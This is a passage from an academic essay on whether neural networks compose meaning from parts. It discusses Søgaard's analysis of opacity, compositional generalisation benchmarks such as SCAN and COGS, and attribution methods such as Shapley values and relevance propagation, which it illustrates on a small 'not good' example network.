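Landgrebe and Smith made a related complaint in 2021, in a passage quoted by Søgaard, that deep networks "are opaque because there is no inherent meaning to the hidden nodes". They prefer systems in which hand-written grammars translate sentences into logical formulas. In a separate reply to them, Søgaard points out that transformers can in theory carry out any computation. If some hand-written grammar understands language, then some possible transformer must too. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't rule out such a model, though training on text might not produce one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a grammar's symbols are meaningful because people gave them meanings, but then those meanings aren't inherent in the symbols either.

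Søgaard's 2024 article on opacity, which doesn't discuss Nefdt, asks whether undefined hidden nodes make a network opaque in the first place. The test is to take a model that people can easily understand, add one property of deep networks, and see whether the model becomes opaque. One starting point is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-else rules that might, for example, put red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and everything else in another. Another is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which combines a separate probability for each feature of the input. Søgaard reaches these verdicts:

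| Property | Søgaard's reasoning | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Nobody can keep track of thousands of nested rules | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities, and small versions are easy to follow | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Small decision trees are nonlinear, as are simple tax systems | No | No |
| Parameters with no defined meaning | A tree can use mass as shorthand for volume times density | No | No |
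| Incremental training | The order of the examples can change even a two-parameter model | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

Size matters because human memory is limited. A reader can understand that a film review counts as positive because eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones. As reviews get longer, there are too many relevant words to keep in mind, even though each still plays the same simple role.

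Søgaard answers the complaint about hidden nodes by comparing them to mass. A hidden node combines several inputs into one quantity, just as mass combines volume and density, and people find it hard to understand only when it combines too many. But people already have the concept of mass. A hidden node might compute 0.4 times one input minus 1.7 times another, and someone could easily understand that formula and still not know what the node stands for. On Søgaard's definition, a network of a few such nodes would not be inference-opaque, because an expert could say why it gives its outputs, but that wouldn't settle whether the nodes are meaningful parts.

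Testing one property at a time can also miss effects that arise only when properties combine. Søgaard replies that some other learning methods share the size, undefined parameters and incremental training of deep networks, and that people usually consider some of them transparent. Søgaard also proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits to having no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

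This hypothesis needs a definition of "small" before any example can refute it. With one, Chalmers's second network would be a useful test. It has only 338 weights, with 13 input units, 13 hidden units and 13 output units. Chalmers showed that it turns active sentences into passive ones but didn't explain how. As the hypothesis stands, if experts couldn't explain it either, Søgaard could still reply that 338 weights are too many to keep in mind.

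### What size would mean for the search

If size is the only source of inference-opacity, opacity gives no reason to think that the parts don't exist. The search for them would be hard mainly because there are so many candidates. A layer of 13 units contains 8,191 groups of one or more units, and a layer of 1,000 contains more than 10³⁰⁰. Nobody could check them all, and in functional composition the parts need not be groups of units. Investigators would have to start from a hypothesis about which parts to look for, such as the constituents a grammarian identifies.

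Søgaard's own remedy is to approximate the network with a smaller model. The best approximation minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ‖θₐ‖₀

The first term adds up the differences between the approximation's outputs, yᵃ, and the original network's outputs, yᵒ. The second counts the approximation's non-zero parameters, and λ sets the strength of this penalty for size.

This could make a network easier to understand without revealing its parts, because the first term compares only outputs. Suppose the original network had stored Evans's 100 sentences as a list. The rule would match the network's outputs just as well, and the penalty on size would favour the rule. The approximation would then be compositional even though the original was not.

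As Søgaard reports, Boge distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts this if what-opacity amounts to inference-opacity, which researchers also attribute to other learning methods, and suspects that the idea rests on the same intuition as Landgrebe and Smith's complaint. But if people can follow a small unit's arithmetic without knowing what it stands for, shrinking a network needn't remove its what-opacity. Even so, what-opacity wouldn't necessarily hide the parts, since Nefdt doesn't require people to know what the parts mean. Raleigh and Knoks (2025) returned to the subject in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*.

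### The dispute in 2026

The arguments for the stronger claim mostly start from general features of neural networks. Millière and Buckner accept that such reasoning can sometimes work, since mathematicians can prove limits on what a transformer can compute. But they argue that studying untrained models often can't settle what trained ones can do. Composition is an example, because even Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a neural network can implement a compositional system.

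In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner conclude from studies of models' internal workings that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with "latent compositional structure". They describe two remaining disputes. The first is whether networks should have the guaranteed reliability of an ideal symbolic system, as some critics expect, or be compared with people, who are sometimes unsystematic, as other researchers do. The second is whether transformers that compose are implementing a classical architecture with a "language of thought", a system of mental symbols with its own grammar.

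In the talk at ANU, Millière described composition in transformers as non-classical. A classical system assigns a discrete symbol to a variable and joins it to other symbols, whereas attention, on his account, allows only a "fuzzy" version of this. If he is right, a model can have meaningful parts without containing a separate symbol for each, and investigators who look only for such symbols could miss those parts.

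## Tests of behaviour and what they leave open

Researchers can test a network for composition without looking inside it, by giving it new combinations of familiar parts. They train the network on the parts and on some ways of combining them, hold back other combinations, and then check its answers on those. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the requirements using P for the basic items (such as words), R for the rules and C for the combinations:

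C(train) ∩ C(test) = ∅, P(test) ⊆ P(train), R(test) ⊆ R(train)

The test combinations do not appear in training, but all their items and rules do. For example, a network trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" has what it needs to carry out "jump twice and turn left". A network that had only memorised whole commands should fail.

### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). It combines 13 English words into 20,910 commands, and the network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump around right" means repeating a right turn and a jump four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the kind Nefdt mainly had in mind.

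After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Another network, trained on only 4%, got about 93% right. But the networks mostly had to join familiar halves, because even with 2% of the commands in training, every test command without "and" or "after" had already appeared there.

Holding out commands more systematically gave very different results. After training on commands that needed at most 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% right on commands that needed 24 to 48. In another experiment, the networks saw "jump" only on its own, together with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute this higher score to the networks having already seen the left-turn action in longer sequences, because other commands,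 such as "walk left", also require it.

Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Extra examples also helped only gradually. With 8 combinations containing "jump" in the training set, a network got 38.3% of the other "jump" combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner who had the rule for "twice" and knew that "jump" was a verb like "walk" would not need 32 examples. But the networks may not have learned that "jump" was such a verb, since a word that appears only in isolation gives little sign of what kind of word it is.

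*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to the study, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so a high score might not demonstrate it.

### New words and new structures

SCAN covers only a sliver of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger fragment and had networks translate sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes:

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

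This means that x₁ is a cat and does the smiling in an event x₂. The training set of 24,155 examples had deliberate gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" appeared as the subject of a sentence but never as the object, and the test included sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covered 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each.

Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two kinds of recurrent network. All three got 96–99% of ordinary new sentences right, but averaged 16–35% on sentences that tested gaps in their training data. Results also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. A score therefore applies to a particular trained network and can be a poor guide to others with the same architecture.

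Most of the correct answers involved a familiar word in a familiar structure. When the structure was new, accuracy was close to zero. In training, phrases like "on the plate" modified only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the networks failed on "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject. Making the transformer five times larger did not help.

Part of the difficulty of COGS came from its notation. Kim and Linzen counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected formula exactly, and they numbered the variables by word position. Writing x₇ for x₁ throughout a formula would leave its meaning unchanged but make the answer count as wrong. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affected scores. However, wrong variable numbers alone accounted for only 0.5% of the errors on deeply nested sentences.

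### Five tests instead of one

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, argued that no single task could capture everything people mean by compositionality. They separated five properties and tested each on an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. In "append swap F G H , repeat I J", "swap" exchanges the first and last letters to give H G F, "repeat" gives I J I J, and "append" joins the two results. On ordinary test items, a recurrent network got 79% right, a convolutional network (which processes neighbouring words in overlapping groups) 85%, and a transformer 92%. Their scores on the five tests were lower in most cases:

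| Property | What the test measures | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Accuracy on pairs of functions never seen together | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | Accuracy on sequences longer than those in training | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Same output after swapping in a synonym seen in similar contexts | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, harder version | The same, with one synonym seen only in very short sequences | 60% | 58% | 90% |
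| Localism | Same output when the network has to process the parts first | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | Tendency to apply a general rule to exceptions | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The localism test comes closest to testing the process. For the example above, the experimenters would have the network work out "swap F G H" and "repeat I J" separately and then give it "append H G F , I J I J". A network that already worked through the parts in this way should produce the same output as before. The transformer did so only 54% of the time, which suggests that it often reached its answers in another way. But the outputs may also have differed because working step by step can give the network longer strings than it saw in training. The training strings had at most five letters, whereas "repeat A B C" produces six.

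The artificial language also limits what a good score can show. Strohmaier points out in the blog post *Compositionality and Transformers* that the language has no variables, quantifiers or negation. On a standard analysis, "hunts a bird" has an open place for whoever does the hunting, and "a cat" fills that place in "A cat hunts a bird". The string-editing language has no open places of this kind.

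### Training a network to compose

Six years after SCAN, its designers, Lake and Baroni (2023), showed in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard transformer could master the "jump" test. They first measured how well people do on a similar task. Twenty-five participants learned made-up words from 14 examples. If "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant doing the previous thing three times, for instance, "dax fep" meant three red circles. Participants gave the answer that followed from the rules 80.7% of the time on ten new instructions. Many of their mistakes had a pattern, such as treating every word as the name of one circle.

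Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small tasks of this type. Each task had its own randomly generated grammar, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples it was given instead of memorising a grammar. The training answers included human-like mistakes. The most systematic of the resulting networks always followed the rules when it gave its top answer. When the researchers sampled from its likely answers instead, it followed the rules 82.4% of the time, close to the human rate.

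A simpler version of the method, which shuffled the meanings of words between tasks, had an error rate of 0.22% on combinations with "jump", compared with 99.27% for the same transformer architecture with ordinary training. The architecture was therefore capable of this generalisation, and the earlier failures had more to do with the networks' training. The network still got every item wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

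### Language models in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, specialised methods had reached near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many relied on extra training data or on drastic changes to the architecture that nobody had shown to work beyond these tests.

Ordinary language models have improved unevenly. In 2026 Fu and Liu fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the training portions of several tests. The models scored 81–84% on COGS and 69–79% on SCAN's "turn left" test, but only 12–23% on SCAN's test of longer sequences. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these figures don't show the limits of current systems.

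Longer tasks are still a problem for more recent models. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe language models as able to solve superhuman tasks but still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Trained by itself, the model improved much less on the long tasks than on the short ones. They also trained it inside a harness, a program that manages what the model reads and does. In the harness, the model wrote code that cut a long text into pieces and passed each piece to a fresh copy of the model. Its results on long tasks then stayed close to its results on short ones, because each copy received a familiar kind of input.

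In the harness, the system divides the task in code that anyone can read. The combined system reaches its answer by operating on identifiable pieces and joining the results, which is a form of process compositionality. But the pieces are stretches of a long document, and the code does not show whether the model composes the meaning of each sentence within them.

More data may also reduce the need for such help. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which larger models and more data led to success on unseen combinations, provided the training data covered enough of the possibilities. It also cites a study in which good coverage did not always lead to success.

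### When nobody knows what the model has read

These tests depend on knowing what was in the network's training data. Kim and Linzen knew that "hedgehog" never appeared as an object in theirs, because they had generated every training sentence. A language model trained on much of the internet has training data that includes sentences about people who like hedgehogs. The data also includes many sentences containing "jump", so leaving "jump twice" out of a fine-tuning set no longer makes the combination new. SCAN has been freely available online for years, so the data may include the test itself.

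*LingGym* (2025), a test of reasoning about languages, checked for this kind of exposure by giving models the sentences without the information needed to answer the questions. A model with no prior knowledge should have scored about 25%. Every model scored higher, and larger models did best. This probably means they had seen some of the languages before, though clues in the answer options could also have raised their scores.

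Not knowing what a model has read makes its successes harder to interpret than its failures. A model that gets a supposedly new combination right may be recalling something it has read, but a failure despite many chances to learn the combination still needs explaining. Made-up words with newly assigned meanings, like those in the 2023 study, reduce the problem because no model can have read what "dax" means in a newly created task. However, the model may still have practised many tasks of the same form.

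### What right and wrong answers leave open

If an experimenter controlled the training data perfectly and the network got every new combination right, this would establish outcome compositionality. It would also rule out a simple list of memorised sentences, like the list one of Evans's speakers uses. But it would not show that the network had operated on the parts the experimenter had in mind.

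Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) explain in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that a test needs to be solvable only by the ability it is meant to measure, and they give an example from studies of animals. In one task, an animal sees a pair of shapes and has to pick another pair with the same relation, such as two identical shapes. Psychologists took success as a sign that the animal grasped "same" and "different", but later experiments indicated that some animals were responding only to how much variety there was in a set of items. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split similarly requires only putting familiar words in positions where the network has already seen them.

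Language models can also arrive at the same answer in different ways. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examined two-step tasks of the form y = g(f(x)). For example, if f gives the opposite of a word and g translates it into French, "hot" becomes "cold" and then "froid". The study found evidence of both compositional processing and direct processing, in which the model goes from x to the same answer without the middle step. Direct processing was more common when a simple shift from the vector for x led to the answer.

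Failure is just as hard to interpret. Vegner and colleagues compare a failing network to a child who understands that hidden objects still exist but is too distracted to look for one. A network might form the right representations in its early layers but lose them, or fail to use them, before the output. Fu and Liu found a milder case, in which training that rewarded correct answers mainly improved the models' first answers and made little difference when the models had many attempts. Before training, the correct answers had often been among the likely outputs, but not the most likely.

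A network may also compose in some cases and not in others. The SCAN networks handled "turn left" far better than "jump", and the COGS networks handled new words better than new structures. Human performance limits what can be concluded from such gaps, because people in the 2023 study got one answer in five wrong. An error rate of that size therefore doesn't show that a system didn't compose.

Other behavioural tests compare a model's judgements with people's rather than with correct answers. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) had people rate 2,800 pairs of sentences for similarity in meaning. (This is James Fodor, not Jerry Fodor of the 1988 dilemma.) The transformers they tested matched the ratings poorly, and methods that added an explicit sentence structure did better. But the comparison relied on a single vector for each sentence. A model could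 represent who did what to whom in its word vectors and lose some of that information when it reduced the sentence to one vector.

### A survey of the field

Researchers disagree about whether behavioural tests are good enough. McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, invited 603 people working on the subject to take a survey, and 79 completed it. The survey defined compositional behaviour roughly as giving a correct output for an input that people regard as made up of parts, whenever the model gives correct outputs for those parts alone or in other combinations.

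This definition keeps Nefdt's Meaningful Parts Principle, since it requires parts that people can identify in more than one context. McCurdy and colleagues say it doesn't require the Knowable Parts Principle, because the parts people identify don't have to correspond to anything in the model's internal computation. Strictly, the definition drops Nefdt's further demand that investigators identify the parts a system uses, but not the Knowable Parts Principle itself.

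The result is a definition of outcome compositionality that a model could meet by memorising. Several respondents objected to this, though 81% accepted the definition as a working one. Vegner and colleagues argue that judging whether a model recombines parts systematically requires knowing where those parts appeared in training.

Just over half of respondents (53%) thought that current behavioural tests were sufficient to show whether a model was capable of compositional behaviour. Marco Baroni, one of SCAN's designers, was among those who called them necessary but not sufficient. A larger majority (82%) thought that current ways of analysing a model's representations were insufficient to find the mechanisms behind such behaviour. Yet 74% denied that investigators need interpretable representations to judge whether a model is capable of compositional behaviour. Many explained that the definition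 was about behaviour, and that the evidence for composition in people is behavioural too. Their answer is compatible with Nefdt's argument, which is about how a system reaches its outputs. For investigating how models do this, McCurdy and colleagues point to studies of their internal workings, such as Lepori and colleagues' work on subnetworks.

In the survey, 88% of respondents rejected the statement that current models showed enough compositional behaviour and that further research on it therefore didn't need high priority. Someone who was impressed by the models but wanted more research could also have rejected it, so the 88% may include people who didn't think the models fell short.

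The answers are also old. The survey opened in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. McCurdy and colleagues invited respondents to revise their answers in the summer of 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Only 15 replied, and ten of them said their views hadn't changed. McCurdy and colleagues took this as a sign that the results still held, but 15 replies are weak evidence, and they came three years before the models of late 2026.

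## Tracing an output back to parts of the input

Attribution methods start from a single answer from a network and calculate how much each part of the input contributed to it, whereas behavioural tests compare the network's answers across many inputs. The parts are pixels or patches in an image and words or tokens in a sentence. A picture of the scores for an image is called a heatmap. Attribution methods directly address the first stage of Nefdt's problem, which is that nobody knows which parts of the input matter to the network. It is more controversial, even among their developers, whether these methods also help explain the processing that follows.

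### What the proponents claim

Nefdt's 2020 paper cites two studies of rationale extraction, which builds the tracing into the system. In the 2016 version by Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola, one network reads a whole review and selects a short passage, and a second network predicts the rating from that passage alone. Words outside the passage can affect the prediction only by influencing which passage is selected. The passage shows which words the second network used, but not how it combined them.

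In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) defends input tracing in a similarly limited form, using a framework from the vision scientist David Marr. Someone who wants to understand a system can ask what it does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the hardware it happens. Zednik holds that heatmaps help with "what" and "why". If the highlighted pixels in a picture of a handwritten 2 look like a 2, they explain why the network answered "2" and not "7". This works only when people can recognise what the highlighted pixels depict.

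How a system works is a question about the states and steps between its input and output, and Zednik says answering it requires looking inside the system. In Zednik's example, a program that assesses loan applicants might combine their data into a learned category that roughly corresponds to "foolhardy". A heatmap could give high scores to an applicant's age and income without showing that the program had formed this category. In these terms, whether a network has process compositionality is a question about how it works.

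Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that heatmaps let people judge which strategy a system has learned and whether that strategy is sensible. But they also say that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, that no such explanation is available yet, and that pixel scores are a reduced substitute.

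*Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, reports that later research aimed to go deeper. In it, Wojciech Samek, a co-author of the 2019 study, compares neural networks to an Airbus A340-600. Engineers must document what each of the aircraft's more than four million parts does, whereas the function of most individual neurons is unknown. None of these researchers claims that a heatmap alone shows how a network composes its answer.

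### The horse classifier

The best-known success of input tracing involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs for testing image classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier that uses Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small regions of an image. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

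In the heatmaps, the network's highest scores fell on the horse and rider, whereas the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the bottom-left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source, and nobody had noticed that such tags appeared mainly on horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

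BIFOLD retells the story in an article about explaining neural networks without mentioning that the classifier at fault was not a neural network. But the network had a similar fault. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye, but discovered it when they used a clustering algorithm to group similar heatmaps. They then found that changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

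These cases count against Nefdt's claim that indirect methods provide information only about outcomes. The two horse classifiers had nearly the same success rate, but tracing showed that they relied on different parts of the picture. That is information about the process, and the edited pictures independently support it. It is limited, though, because it doesn't show what the Fisher vector classifier did with the tag or how the neural network combined the horse with the rider.

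### Three ways to divide an output

Attribution methods divide an output among the inputs, and they differ in how they do it. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes when each one arrives, and averages these changes over every possible order. For input i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

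Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that doesn't include i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Integrated gradients instead change all the inputs together, gradually, from a baseline x′ to their actual values x. At each point on the way, the method measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in input i:

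IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the inputs move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The baseline is often zero, or a black image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Samek and others introduced in 2015, works backwards through the network's layers. It starts with the output as the total relevance, then divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

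Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

The number zᵢⱼ is what unit i sent to unit j, and zⱼ is the total that unit j received. The process ends at the input, where each pixel or word has a score.

In all three methods, the scores add up to the output or to its difference from the baseline, apart from approximation error and any relevance that stays on a bias. Because a total can be divided in more than one way, these scores are only one possible breakdown of the output.

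### "Good" and "not good"

A very small network illustrates the problem. It has two inputs, "not" and "good", each of which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. It has two hidden units, A and B:

A = ReLU(good − not)
B = ReLU(good + not − 1)
output = A − B

ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Unit A is active for "good" without "not", and unit B only when both words are present:

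| Input | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The network treats "good" as positive and "not good" as negative, while "not" has no effect alone. For the input "good", all three methods give "good" a score of 1. For "not good", they disagree:

| Method | Score for "not" | Score for "good" | Left on the bias |
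|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | – |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −0.5 | −0.5 | – |
| Basic relevance propagation | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Shapley values average each word's effect on the output over both orders in which the words can be added. If "not" is added first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the output from 0 to −1. If "good" is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and "not" then lowers it by 2. The average change is −1 for "not" and 0 for "good".

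For integrated gradients, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Unit A always receives 0, because the inputs are equal and cancel out. Unit B becomes active halfway, and from there each input lowers the output at a rate of 1, so each input scores −0.5. This result depends on the usual convention of setting ReLU's slope at 0, which is undefined, to 0. If the slope were set to ½, the scores would be −1 and 0, like the Shapley values.

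In relevance propagation, unit A has no relevance because its activation is 0, and unit B has −1. Unit B received 1 from "not", 1 from "good" and −1 from the bias, for a total of 1. Dividing its relevance in proportion to these inputs gives −1 to each word and +1 to the bias. This also depends on a convention. If the total included only the words, each would get −0.5.

None of the three divisions is a mistake, because each follows from its own definition of a contribution, but none shows that "not" reverses "good". Each method could give the same result for this input on a network in which the words' effects just add up. A network with an output of −1 × not, which ignores "good" and treats "not" as a negative word, would have the same Shapley values. An output of −0.5 × not − 0.5 × good would have the same integrated gradients, and 1 − not − good would have the same propagated scores, including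 the +1 on the bias.

Comparing inputs shows that the contribution of "good" depends on context, since its score falls from 1 when it appears alone to 0, −0.5 or −1 after "not". But the scores for a single sentence give only the contribution of each part, not how the parts combine.

In large networks, the choice of method can matter just as much. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) traced an image network's outputs for "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog" on a picture that contained both animals. When they used the basic rule in every layer, the two heatmaps highlighted much the same areas. In ReLU networks, this method amounts to multiplying each input by the output's slope. The heatmaps separated the cat from the dog when the researchers used different rules in different layers.

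Kohlbrenner and colleagues also measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. This measure is useful only if the network relies on the object. They checked this by covering either the object or its background, and covering the object lowered the output more. This check is evidence of which region matters, but it doesn't establish how the network combines features within that region.

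### Scores for combinations

Other methods measure combination directly. The interaction between two inputs is the part of their joint effect that isn't the sum of their separate effects. For "not" and "good", it is:

f(not, good) − f(not) − f(good) + f(neither) = −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2

If the words' effects simply added up, the output for "not good" would be 1. The actual output is −1, so the interaction is −2. The Shapley values divide this interaction equally between the words, adding −1 to each word's separate effect. "Good" therefore goes from 1 to 0, and "not" from 0 to −1.

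In a longer sentence, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)]

Here S ranges over sets of the other words. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so researchers estimate the index from a sample. The pairs don't capture interactions among three or more words.

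Contextual decomposition gives a phrase its own score. It moves forward through the network, splitting what each unit receives into a portion p from the phrase and a portion r from everything else. In a version for ReLU networks, the phrase's portion after the ReLU is ReLU(p), and the remaining portion is ReLU(p + r) − ReLU(p). Any bias is divided between the two portions in proportion to their sizes.

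Suppose the chosen phrase is "good", in the input "not good". Unit A receives 1 from "good" and −1 from "not", so "good" gets a score of ReLU(1) = 1. Unit B receives 1 from each word, and each word is assigned half the bias, so "good" gets 0.5. The output is A − B, so the final score for "good" is 0.5. The same steps give "not" a score of −0.5 and the whole phrase "not good" a score of −1. The two words' scores add up to 0, so the phrase contributes something that its words don't contribute when scored separately.

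Hierarchical explanations extend this idea to whole sentences. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) surveys several such methods. A typical one starts with single words and repeatedly merges neighbouring groups according to their scores until they form the full sentence. The result resembles a grammarian's tree diagram. If "not" and "good" merge before either joins "the film was", the network's output depends on them in a way that fits the grammar. But the procedure would produce a tree for any network, including one that had memorised its answers.

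Interaction is also different from composition. A network that assigns each word a number and adds them up composes very simply, and all its interactions are zero. A memorised list of the four outputs in the example composes nothing, yet has an interaction of −2. A strong interaction between words doesn't show that they form a constituent either. In "the kitten sleeps quietly", "kitten" and "sleeps" might interact strongly because the sentence combines its subject with its verb, even though "kitten sleeps" is not a constituent. Interaction scores are therefore most useful for testing a specific hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that "not" reverses whatever it applies to predicts a negative interaction with "good" and a positive one with "bad", across many sentences.

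### Scores that pass through hidden units

One part of an input can matter for several reasons, and an ordinary heatmap combines them into a single score. Concept relevance propagation separates them by selecting hidden units and, during the backward pass, setting the relevance of all other units in that layer to zero. The resulting heatmap shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output through the selected units. Researchers then look for pictures in which the same units were highly relevant, to get an idea of what the units represent.

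Chormai and colleagues describe the general form. If a layer contains groups of units that each represent a concept, the method first finds the relevance of each concept k and then traces it to each pixel p. This gives a joint score Rₚₖ for every pair, and the scores add up to the output:

output = Σₚ Σₖ Rₚₖ

Concepts often don't correspond to particular units, so Chormai and colleagues search for them in combinations of units. They insert a step that rotates a layer's activations into several groups and then rotates them back, which leaves the output unchanged. An algorithm chooses the rotation so that the groups capture distinct patterns of relevance. When an image network's output was "basketball", four groups produced separate heatmaps that highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

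These four groups are good candidates for meaningful parts, because each is a recognisable feature that contributes to the output through its own portion of the layer. But the researchers chose to look for four, and people named the groups afterwards from the heatmaps. The scores would also add up to the output with another rotation. BIFOLD reports that researchers also applied concept relevance propagation to a network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and that the network's features matched regions the disease is known to affect. The match makes the diagnoses more credible, but it doesn't show how the network weighs one region against another.

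In the "not good" network, all the relevance for the input "good" flows through unit A. For "not good", it all flows through unit B, which is active only when both words are present. Passing scores through hidden units would therefore show an investigator that the network has a unit for the combination, which the scores for individual words don't indicate.

But the investigator would miss the effect of "not" on unit A. In "not good", "not" cancels the effect of "good" on this unit, so its activation is 0 and it receives no relevance. Half of the interaction of −2 comes from unit A switching off, and the other half from unit B switching on. Inactive units receive no relevance, so the method can overlook a word that keeps a unit inactive, as negation may often do.

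### Image parts used jointly or as alternatives

Researchers can also use explanations to compare how whole families of networks combine parts. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They divided each of 5,000 images into a grid of 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches sufficient for the network's answer. A set was sufficient if the network was at least 90% as confident in that answer with all other patches blurred as it was with the whole image.

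They then removed patches from each sufficient set one by one, and counted the smaller sets that still gave at least half the original confidence. If there are many such sets, each patch adds some evidence and the network can do without a few. If there are few, the network needs nearly the whole set, but it may have other sufficient sets to fall back on. The averages per image for some of the networks were as follows:

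| Network | Type | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Newer convolutional | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
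| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer that learned partly from a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most transformers base a decision on many patches jointly, while traditional convolutional networks can rely on any one of several small sets. To their surprise, attention was not the main cause of this difference. They retrained versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with a different method of normalisation, the step that keeps activations within a convenient range. Switching from layer normalisation, which works across all of a layer's channels, to batch normalisation, which treats each channel separately, reduced the number of smaller sets by almost 80%, for instance from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few large activations dominate the decision.

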